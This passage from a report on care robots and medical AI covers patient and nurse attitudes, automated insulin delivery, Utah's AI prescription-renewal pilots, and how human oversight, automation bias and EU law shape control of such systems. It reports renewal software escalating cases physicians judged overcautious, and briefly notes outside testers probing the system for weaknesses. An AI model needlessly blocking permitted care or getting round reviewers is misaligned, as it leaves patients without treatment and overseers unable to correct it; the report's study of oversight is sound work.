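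Two participants felt more at ease with the robot because it could not judge them. Another compared it to a self-service checkout because she could get her information quickly and go home, but she would then have checked her understanding with a pharmacist. A fourth wanted a button to call staff. Nearly all participants saw a benefit in keeping a pharmacist involved, though not necessarily nearby.

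When the conversation went wrong, some of the women blamed themselves. One began to pronounce her words more carefully, and the most enthusiastic participant felt it was her fault if the robot did not acknowledge what she had said. Viewers in Wang and colleagues' experiment also blamed the user more often than the robot. Blaming oneself could make deference dangerous. One of the six noticed that Furhat had moved on without taking account of what she said about allergies, but a customer who assumed she had spoken unclearly might not have suspected the robot.

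Comments from six volunteers who needed no pills cannot show how customers in general would behave, but they do suggest that a patient may tell a robot things she would hide from a person. Ruth might admit to a machine that she has been skipping tablets for months because it will not look disappointed, even if she doesn't believe it knows much about blood pressure. But another volunteer said that customers might give a robot untrue answers just to get to the next question.

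### Nurses who want the last word

Critical care nurses have training, monitors and colleagues to help them check a machine. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven online focus groups with 38 of these nurses from two hospitals in Istanbul. The groups discussed five scenarios, including one in which an AI system made a persuasive but misleading recommendation.

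The nurses wanted AI to make suggestions rather than give instructions. They said they would check a recommendation against the monitor and then against the patient, because the monitor might be wrong too. One pointed out that nurses question even doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow a machine blindly.

They also tied authority to accountability. If a nurse follows a bad recommendation and the patient comes to harm, she is held accountable and the machine is not, so she must be free to reject its advice. This is a good argument against making nurses carry out a machine's decisions, but it does not show that a nurse's judgement is better than the machine's.

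The nurses were especially cautious about medication. One said that a robot should not administer it at all, though he might allow it under his supervision if the technology improved. Another would not let a robot into a patient's room in his absence. But the nurses welcomed help with calculating doses, records and transport. A likely reason is that a nurse can check a calculation before it affects the patient, but may be too late to stop a robot that gives the drug itself. Danger alone does not explain the difference, because a miscalculated dose can also kill.

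These were mostly predictions, since 35 of the 38 nurses, whose average age was under 28, had never or only rarely used AI for problems in intensive care. People who discuss a misleading recommendation with colleagues have time to become suspicious, which they may not have on a night shift with alarms sounding. Sengul and colleagues acknowledge that nurses might respond differently in practice.

Evidence from staff who have worked with a robot is scarce. Müller and colleagues searched three databases for studies from 2015 to 2025 that measured medical staff's trust during real interaction with a robot, and found three. In an American study, 17 doctors and nurses received advice on decisions from a Nao robot or from a computer. They complied with both about equally and trusted both more when the advice was good.

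In the French study, 30 healthcare workers trusted a robot more if the researchers introduced it as a character rather than a machine, and more still if its face was very expressive. Neither change made the robot more reliable, but Müller and colleagues list a personal introduction and an expressive face among the ways to foster trust. A hospital should be wary of both in a robot that handles medicines, because they could encourage staff to check it less.

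In Estonia, 11 of 20 nursing clinic staff (55 percent) rated a robot as trustworthy before they used it. Two weeks later, only five staff answered the questionnaire and three of them (60 percent) rated it as trustworthy, so the increase may not be real.

### Family carers and "a robot or nothing"

*User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes focus groups and interviews that Dutch researchers held about a planned robot that would recognise emotions and act on its own. They spoke to 14 family carers, 32 professionals, seven people with intellectual disabilities and four people with dementia. Participants liked the idea of reminders for medicines and appointments, but strongly opposed letting a robot feed or wash anyone. Because they did not trust the technology enough, people in every group thought professionals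 would need to verify the robot's interventions.

One family carer was more welcoming, and explained that the choice was not between a robot and a care worker: "No, it's a robot or nothing." The carer expected their father to enjoy the robot and wanted to see his reaction before judging it. This is a sensible way to decide whether to try a robot. But when families accept one because nobody else will come, their acceptance shows how much they need help and is only weak evidence that they think the robot should make decisions.

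The Dutch carers saw their robot as an addition to professional care. Like the American carers who designed a "bad guy" robot, they did not ask for a robot that would choose the treatment. The Dutch participants had the opportunity to discuss this, because their study defined autonomy as the robot's ability to make decisions independently.

One of the people with dementia preferred a human visitor because a person can offer a counterargument, and said that you can't tell a robot what is right and wrong. By contrast, a resident with an intellectual disability, who felt that support workers always judge a little, valued a listener without opinions. Both wanted someone to listen to them rather than make decisions for them. All four people with dementia were living independently when the study began, so the study provides little evidence about people who can no longer follow an explanation of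 their medicines.

Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026) ran a larger survey of the general public, *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*. They questioned 235 adults online, most of them in the Lisbon area. Respondents were more willing to accept a robot's help with practical tasks, including managing medication, than with bathing, dressing or using the toilet. They also rated its usefulness well above their emotional trust in it. The youngest generation reported more fear and discomfort than the older ones.

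The survey used a standard list of activities that groups medication management with shopping, housework and transport. This grouping makes sense for measuring independence, but it does not separate sorting tablets from deciding whether to take them. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues also chose their participants deliberately and warn against generalising from them. The respondents were not answering as patients with a treatment decision to make.

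### Who can check the robot

| | Left to the robot | Wanted from a person | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, or people playing them | The time of a dose, advice on supplements or on a familiar medicine | A pharmacist to confirm the advice, or someone who can argue back | They were not deciding about their own prescribed medicines |
| Family carers | Reminders and company | Professionals to verify what the robot does | Only 14 carers, discussing a robot that did not yet exist |
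| Critical care nurses | Dose calculations, records and transport | Their own approval before anything affects the patient | Almost no experience with such systems |

The researchers asked patients and nurses very different questions, which may explain why the table seems to show that patients defer to robots and nurses do not. Wang and colleagues asked their viewers which of two times they would choose, while the Istanbul nurses had an hour or more to discuss trust and responsibility. If someone asked a busy nurse whether a dose was due at four or five, and a screen showed four, she might defer as readily as the viewers did. Patients who had an hour to discuss who should control their medicines might insist on making the final decision themselves.

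The groups also differ in what they can check. A nurse in intensive care can look at the patient, read the monitor and ask the colleague at the next bed. A daughter who gets an alert at work can only telephone. At home in the evening, Ruth has only her memory and the label on the sachet, which came from the same stored prescription as the robot's instruction. She may follow the robot because she has no quick way to find out whether it is wrong. A telephone number for a pharmacist who can see her current prescription would help her more than giving the robot a friendlier voice.

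To find out what patients think a robot is entitled to do, researchers would have to follow people who take their own medicines at home and ask them separately whether the robot's record is correct, whether they usually do what the robot tells them, and whether they would be doing anything wrong if they ignored it. Ruth could believe the record and follow the robot's instructions on most days, and still think there was nothing wrong with ignoring them.

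## Letting a machine decide part of a treatment

Ruth's dispenser decides when to open its tray and when to send an alert, and her doctor decides everything else about the tablet. Other machines already decide more. Some insulin pumps change doses without anyone's approval, and in Utah a company's software has begun to handle prescription renewals. A care robot could run similar software.

### Five decisions about a treatment

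A health service could separately delegate at least five decisions to a machine: renewing a prescription, adjusting a dose, starting a treatment, stopping one, and choosing between treatments. These decisions differ in whether a mistake can be undone, whether a machine can measure the result, and how much the right answer depends on what the patient cares about.

| Decision | Can someone undo a mistake? | Can a machine measure the result? | How much depends on the patient's values? |
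|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing | Usually, if someone notices before the next renewal | Partly: pharmacy records show supply, not whether the drug still suits her | Little while she is content with the drug |
| Adjusting a dose | Often, if the drug acts and wears off quickly | Well, if a sensor tracks the effect | Little once she has agreed a target |
| Starting | Often, but a severe allergic reaction may do lasting harm | Only after a sound diagnosis, and sometimes after weeks | A good deal |
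| Stopping | Often, but stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous | Poorly for preventive drugs, because nobody sees the stroke that did not happen | A good deal, especially near the end of life |
| Choosing | Not after surgery, and only partly after chemotherapy | Poorly, because the options do different kinds of good | Most of all |

These ratings are rough, and decisions in the same row can differ widely. A pump can correct an insulin dose within hours, while a doctor who raises an antidepressant dose may wait weeks to learn whether it helped.

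Renewing a prescription carries risks, although it looks like the safest decision to hand to a machine because a doctor has already made the other choices. Each renewal repeats those choices, including any that no longer suit the patient. Refusing to renew can also amount to stopping a treatment if the patient runs out of tablets before she can reach a doctor.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

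Automated insulin delivery is an accepted case of a machine adjusting doses. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it day and night. Too little does damage over years and can become an emergency within a day. Too much can kill within hours. The device combines a glucose sensor, a pump and a control program, which repeat a loop about every five minutes:

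1. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin.
2. The program predicts the glucose level a short time ahead, allowing for insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted.
3. It compares the prediction with a target.
4. The pump raises, lowers or stops the background flow of insulin, and in some systems adds a correcting dose.
5. The next readings show the effect, and the program adjusts again.

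A much simplified example with invented settings shows how a program can set the flow of insulin. The background flow is 1 unit an hour, and the target is 110 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood. The program raises or lowers the flow by 0.01 units an hour for each milligram the predicted level is above or below the target. The flow therefore rises to 1.7 units an hour if the program predicts 180 and falls to 0.7 if it predicts 80. A separate rule stops the flow when the prediction is below 70, and another caps the flow at a fixed maximum.

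The clinician and patient enter the program's settings. In most systems the patient also tells the program about meals, because food raises glucose faster than insulin from a pump can lower it. She can choose a higher glucose target before exercise, or switch the automation off.

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared such a system with an ordinary pump and sensor in 168 people. The share of time spent in the target range of 70 to 180 rose from 61 to 71 percent with automation and stayed at 59 percent in the comparison group. The adjusted difference of 11 percentage points amounts to more than two and a half hours a day. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

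In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva and colleagues (2025) tested automated delivery in 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. Over 13 weeks, time in the target glucose range rose from 48 to 64 percent with automation and from 51 to 52 percent without it. Both groups had glucose sensors, so the sensor alone cannot explain the difference. But people who join such trials are willing to wear and look after the equipment, so the results may not apply to someone who cannot.

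The stakes are clearly not low, but this delegation is acceptable partly because it gets good results. The program works toward a target that the patient has accepted, and it can measure its progress every few minutes. It changes the dose in small steps, so it can use the next reading to correct a poor decision before that decision does much harm. No clinician could approve up to 288 adjustments a day, so the Istanbul nurses' demand to approve everything beforehand would make the treatment impossible.

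The patient also keeps her right to refuse, because she can disconnect the insulin pump. Choosing a glucose target involves a value judgement, since someone who lives alone may fear low blood glucose at night more than a slightly high average, but she and her clinician can discuss this and change the setting. The program could not determine from glucose readings whether she should have insulin at all.

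### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the company Doctronic would handle prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions. The programme runs in a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily stops enforcing certain rules against one company.

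The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

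A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. It then asks whether the drug is working and whether she has side effects, allergies or new illnesses, or takes other medicines. If the answers fit its guidelines, it recommends renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must refer the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to a physician.

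The agreement sets out three phases of review:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would reveal little about heart drugs. But a group can still contain very different drugs. The original list put cholesterol tablets in the same group as flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, so the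 group could have advanced with hardly any renewals of its riskiest drug. The state has since removed flecainide and the painkiller ingredient butalbital.

The agreement also lists the measures on which the software must do well, such as how often physicians agree with it, but sets no passing score for any of them.

If Ruth used this service, the question about side effects would give her a chance to report her dizziness, which her dispenser never gave her. The software should then send her case to a physician. But if she rushed and answered "none", the pharmacy records would make her look like a reliable patient, because they show that she collected her tablets but not that she left them in the tray. The agreed procedure does not use a dispenser's log at any step.

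Even a mistaken renewal would not override her refusal, because it settles only what the pharmacy may supply.

### Results per 100 requests

The state published results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report them as percentages. Out of 100 requests, they work out as follows:

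| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **72** |
| First physician agreed | 65.5 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 4.3 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate on the information available | 2.2 |
| **Software escalated the case** | **28** |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 19.3 |
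| Physician thought it overcautious | 8.7 |

The first physician agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and either the first or the second agreed with 97 percent. The higher figure is biased in the software's favor because a second physician reviewed a recommendation only when the first had questioned it, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also checked the cases the first approved, they might have questioned some of those.

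The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a fall, the physician could agree with the software's decision even though it was wrong. Reviewers might also miss errors that they could see in that information.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some disagreements were ordinary differences of medical opinion, but it doesn't show that patients did well.

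According to an early safety update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious incident after about three months. Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to assess the cases in which its software and its clinicians disagreed, and rated none of those it reported as worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

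A few hundred cases can rule out only frequent harm. Even if 250 renewals caused no serious injury, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients a delay by reducing the 8.7 overcautious escalations, but it might also add to the 2.2 renewals that neither physician supported. In its data sheet, the state welcomed overcaution in a new system and said that officials were not rushing to reduce it. A company that wants more automatic approvals has an interest in where the threshold is set, so the regulator should have to approve any change to it.

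### The licensing board's demand and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending immediate suspension of the programme. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It objected on medical grounds that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, in which someone adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension in May.

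The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time and that the board's role was advisory. In Axios's *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, said the company was following the process as designed.

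The physician's approval addresses fears about the first phase well, but the purpose of that phase is to decide whether the software can continue without it. The state made a better argument two weeks later in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares the software with ordinary practice. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue, with little individual review. Most states let pharmacists supply a limited refill based on the dispensing record when they cannot reach the prescriber. About 22 percent of adults in Utah had no primary care provider in 2023, so without the software, some patients may have a gap in treatment.

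The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is limited, because a pharmacist may know the customer and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A full health record is also most helpful in long-term treatment, because it can show that kidney function has worsened or that a drug now lowers blood pressure too far. The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that it record their reasons if they declined. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, and that the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory tests.

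That last argument is weak, because the same memorandum proposes laboratory tests for several drugs that were still on the list. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at about 90 days. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These sensible precautions support the board's claim that some renewals are more than paperwork.

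*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026, adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for other care, and that automatic renewal could remove this opportunity. It also objects that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for errors, and the office agreed. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals, and it now reports that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

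A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, which the office presents as a guarantee that someone is accountable. But that physician may never have considered the patient's case. Under the signed agreement, the state will not take certain disciplinary action against a physician who relies on the software, serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and companies must carry insurance or cover the risk themselves.

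Relations between the two bodies have since improved. They set up a joint working group, and the office began an independent review of the results. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and it could continue after that only if the office made a new decision.

### From renewing to starting

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises three more pilots that Utah announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draw up exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health goes further because its software can choose and start a drug for mild to moderate acne.

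Patients scan their faces with Nolla's app and enter their medical history. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains that the software then grades the acne and picks from eight creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the software sends them. For the next 400 patients, they review prescriptions weekly, after they have been sent. They then check at least 10 percent each month. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that AI tools should not practise medicine on their own.

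The state treats starting a drug as a heavier responsibility than renewing one. Before Nolla can move to after-the-fact review, its software must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time and miss none of the conditions that should stop a prescription. A serious adverse event returns the whole pilot to full review. The software must also turn away or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected.

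Even so, starting an acne cream may be safer than renewing a blood thinner. The cream's likely side effects are redness and peeling, which the patient can see, and she can stop using it that evening. With a blood thinner, the first sign that a renewal was wrong could be a bleed in the brain. Under its stated rule, the office is less willing to test the software as the harm from a wrong answer becomes greater and harder to undo. The rule leaves out the patient's values. These matter little in choosing between two creams, but a regulator who applied the rule to cancer treatment would need to add them.

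Utah also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools with outside evaluators. An Intermountain executive quoted in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) expected up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035. A shortage of doctors is a serious reason to look for help, but it does not make a machine's decisions more accurate.

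### Federal law and other states

Utah can suspend only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The office maintains that its pilots do not affect the FDA's powers. The FDA's restraint is a weak basis for the pilots, since the agency could change its mind without any change in the law.

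Lawyers also disagree about whether such software is a medical device that needs FDA authorisation, according to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*. Automated insulin systems go through FDA review before they reach the American market. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a prescriber if the state concerned had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

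Other states may face Utah's dispute. The law firm Hooper Lundy names Arizona, Delaware and Texas as states with active sandboxes where it is unsettled who oversees clinical AI. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Utah is considering several permanent arrangements, including one modelled on a doctor's career, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the AI would complete a supervised "digital residency", and the state would provide continuing discipline.

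The federal health research agency, ARPA-H, is also funding more ambitious software through Advocate, a programme it launched to build AI agents that help manage cardiovascular disease. This care normally includes changing doses, and a home blood-pressure cuff could supply the readings, as a glucose sensor does for a pump. But the cuff would not detect Ruth's dizziness or the tablets left in her tray, so the software might raise her dose by mistake, as a doctor who didn't know about them might.

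## What human oversight adds

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person check, correct or stop a machine's decision before, during or after it takes effect. If software proposed raising Ruth's dose, a nurse who checked the proposal might notice that Ruth had been leaving her tablets in the tray, and stop the change. The nurse would need the dispenser's log as well as the blood-pressure readings, and time to read both. How much oversight protects Ruth depends on when the person steps in and what they can find out.

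### Before, during and after a decision

A person has the most control over a robot when it needs approval before each action. Ruth's robot would hold every dose until a nurse approved it, much as physicians approve every renewal in the first phase of Utah's pilot. The nurse could catch a tablet that the doctor had cancelled that morning, or a packet meant for a neighbour. But she would need to be told about the dizziness to take it into account, and Ruth would have to wait for her tablets whenever the nurse was busy.

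The robot can act by itself while a nurse watches on a screen, with the power to stop it. This works well for mistakes that build up slowly. If the robot has reminded Ruth eleven times since six o'clock, the nurse can still prevent a twelfth reminder. But the nurse may not catch a wrong tablet in time, because Ruth could swallow it within a minute of its release.

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards comes too late for the patient concerned, but it can reveal a fault that affects many people, such as a software update that moved everyone's evening dose to the afternoon. It can easily miss rare faults. If a service checks 50 of the 1,000 decisions its robots make in a month, and ten of the 1,000 are wrong, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample contains none of those ten.

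Escalation passes a case from the robot to a human who can decide it. The robot can escalate only the problems it detects. It can report a jammed tray or two missed doses, but an outdated prescription looks normal in its data. Ruth can report her dizziness, which no sensor records, but she may not notice that a tablet is the wrong strength if it looks like her usual one. A patient confused by an infection may not call at all.

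A sensible service would combine these arrangements. A nurse could approve every change to Ruth's doses or schedule, since such changes are rare and affect her for weeks. The robot could release routine doses without approval. Somebody could review a sample of logs each month, and both Ruth and the robot could call the nurse.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer can correct a machine only if she has the information to see that it is wrong, the time to look, the skill to judge, and the power to change the outcome. The information has to come from somewhere other than the machine, because a nurse who compares the robot's instruction with the robot's own stored prescription cannot tell whether that prescription is wrong. A home care worker may lack the skill to see what Ruth's dizziness could mean, and a nurse who can only click "acknowledged" cannot change the outcome.

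The nurse who reviews the robot's decisions must also sometimes disagree with them. If she has approved all 3,000 decisions that reached her this year, the robot may have made no mistakes, or she may have stopped checking. The service could test whether she is still checking by adding a few deliberately wrong cases to her queue, with a block that keeps them from reaching any patient.

### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

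Researchers also call overtrust in a machine's output automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it in medical experts who estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour cells, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The experimenters recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25 percent. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts switched from one side of that threshold to the other to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

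Harmful changes made up about 7 percent of all assessments, with or without time pressure, although time pressure made the errors larger. When the advice was wrong, the experts must have given in to it more than 7 percent of the time, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right. The figures are simple counts, without a statistical test. They still cast doubt on the obvious remedy of making overseers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer, because these experts had already done so.

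Another remedy is for the software to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine American states, who made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made the clinicians less accurate than they were alone, both by treating more patients who did not need treatment and by failing to treat more who did. Withholding the wrong predictions improved accuracy overall, but the clinicians still left too many patients untreated, especially if they had no experience with AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A nurse could make the same mistake about a patient whose robot sends no alerts.

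An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the drop was smaller but still large, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

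Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. A second nurse who sees the first nurse's decision may therefore be a weaker check than she seems.

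Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found clear bias had used online workers with no stake in the result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented findings in 6.5 percent of the answers from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually caught these, and cardiologists who used AMIE made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5 percent is based on the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any invented findings they missed.

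People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a non-medical experiment, 9 percent of 1,592 members of the public and 3.9 percent of American military cadets followed wrong advice from an AI. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. On tasks like that one, giving a human the final decision could make the result worse. However, the trial used written cases, so no patient could mention a symptom missing from the file.

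### Alerts that nobody acts on

Escalation fails if the person who receives the message ignores it. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87 percent. At one large hospital, a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers judged 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system, and a more selective version produced 75 percent fewer alerts.

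Overriding an alert can also be good care. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about treating high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, of which clinicians overrode 742. They most often said they would measure the pressure again (283), review the chart (188) or talk to the patient (179). Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. If an alert recommended a higher dose for Ruth, her doctor would be right to override it for that reason. But the count does not show how often clinicians who said they would talk to the patient did so.

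A patient's history can strongly affect whether clinicians override an alert. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might slow the breakdown of common painkillers. They overrode 60 percent of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but only 4 percent, calculated from the published counts, for other patients. The clinicians may have reasoned that patients who had taken the drugs before had come to no harm, or they may have renewed a familiar drug out of habit. A service that monitors Ruth's nurse would also need to tell these explanations apart, so it should look at her reasons for dismissing alerts as well as how often she does.

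### How many minutes a nurse has

Suppose a nurse has two hours in each shift for alerts from dispensers, and every patient has four dose times a day. The number of alerts is the number of patients times four times the share of doses missed. Dividing 120 minutes by that number gives the time she has for each alert. The figures below are invented.

| Patients | Alerts if 5% of doses are missed | Minutes for each | Alerts if 10% are missed | Minutes for each |
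|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 10 | 24 | 5 |
| 120 | 24 | 5 | 48 | 2.5 |
| 240 | 48 | 2.5 | 96 | 1.25 |

If opening the record, ringing the patient and writing to the doctor takes eight minutes, the nurse can deal properly with 15 alerts in two hours. With four doses per patient a day and 5 percent of doses leading to an alert, that covers 75 patients. With 240 patients, she could do little more than read each message and close it. Approving every dose beforehand would be harder still, because 120 patients need 480 approvals a day. A nurse who did nothing else for seven and a half hours would have 56 seconds for each.

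The robot could reduce the nurse's workload by waiting half an hour before it reports a late vitamin, or by including the patient's reason in the message. A note such as "Left the tablet because it makes her dizzy" saves the nurse several minutes of finding out why. The effort needed to correct the robot matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra work. If the nurse can accept a robot's proposal with one tap but has to fill in a form to reject it, the service should expect few rejections.

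### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, which would matter to Ruth if she lived in Finland rather than England. Under *Article 14* on the European Commission's website, makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
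- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a human to approve each medical decision. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unequally the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the maker and the organisation that uses the system. The maker has to make it possible for staff to be aware of the bias, but it does not control staffing. A nurse who understands automation bias may still have only 75 seconds to review each of 96 alerts.

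Article 14 covers a medical device if it meets two conditions in *Article 6* on the European Commission's website. The AI must be the device itself or a safety component of it, and device law must require an outside body to assess the product. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment currently needs such an assessment. Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification, according to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on Mondaq, a legal news site.

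The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and changed some of them.

| Product | Does Article 14 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes, though the Commission may limit duties that device law already covers equally well | 2 August 2028 |
| A model already on sale before then, with no significant change in design | Only if it is intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
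| Mobile robot that counts only as machinery | Not directly, but the Commission must add matching duties to the machinery rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Dispenser that only follows a timer | Probably not, because a timer is not AI | None |

Under the second row, a company could start selling a robot in July 2028 and keep selling the same model to private homes for years without meeting Article 14.

The rules for devices may loosen further. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that a proposed reform would let makers self-certify some treatment software for non-serious conditions, which would take that software out of the high-risk class. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* adds that the proposal would remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission put specific ones back.

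In December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted to remove duplicate AI requirements for medical devices. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned of new risks to patients. Its members earn money from independent tests, which is a reason for caution but does not refute the warning.

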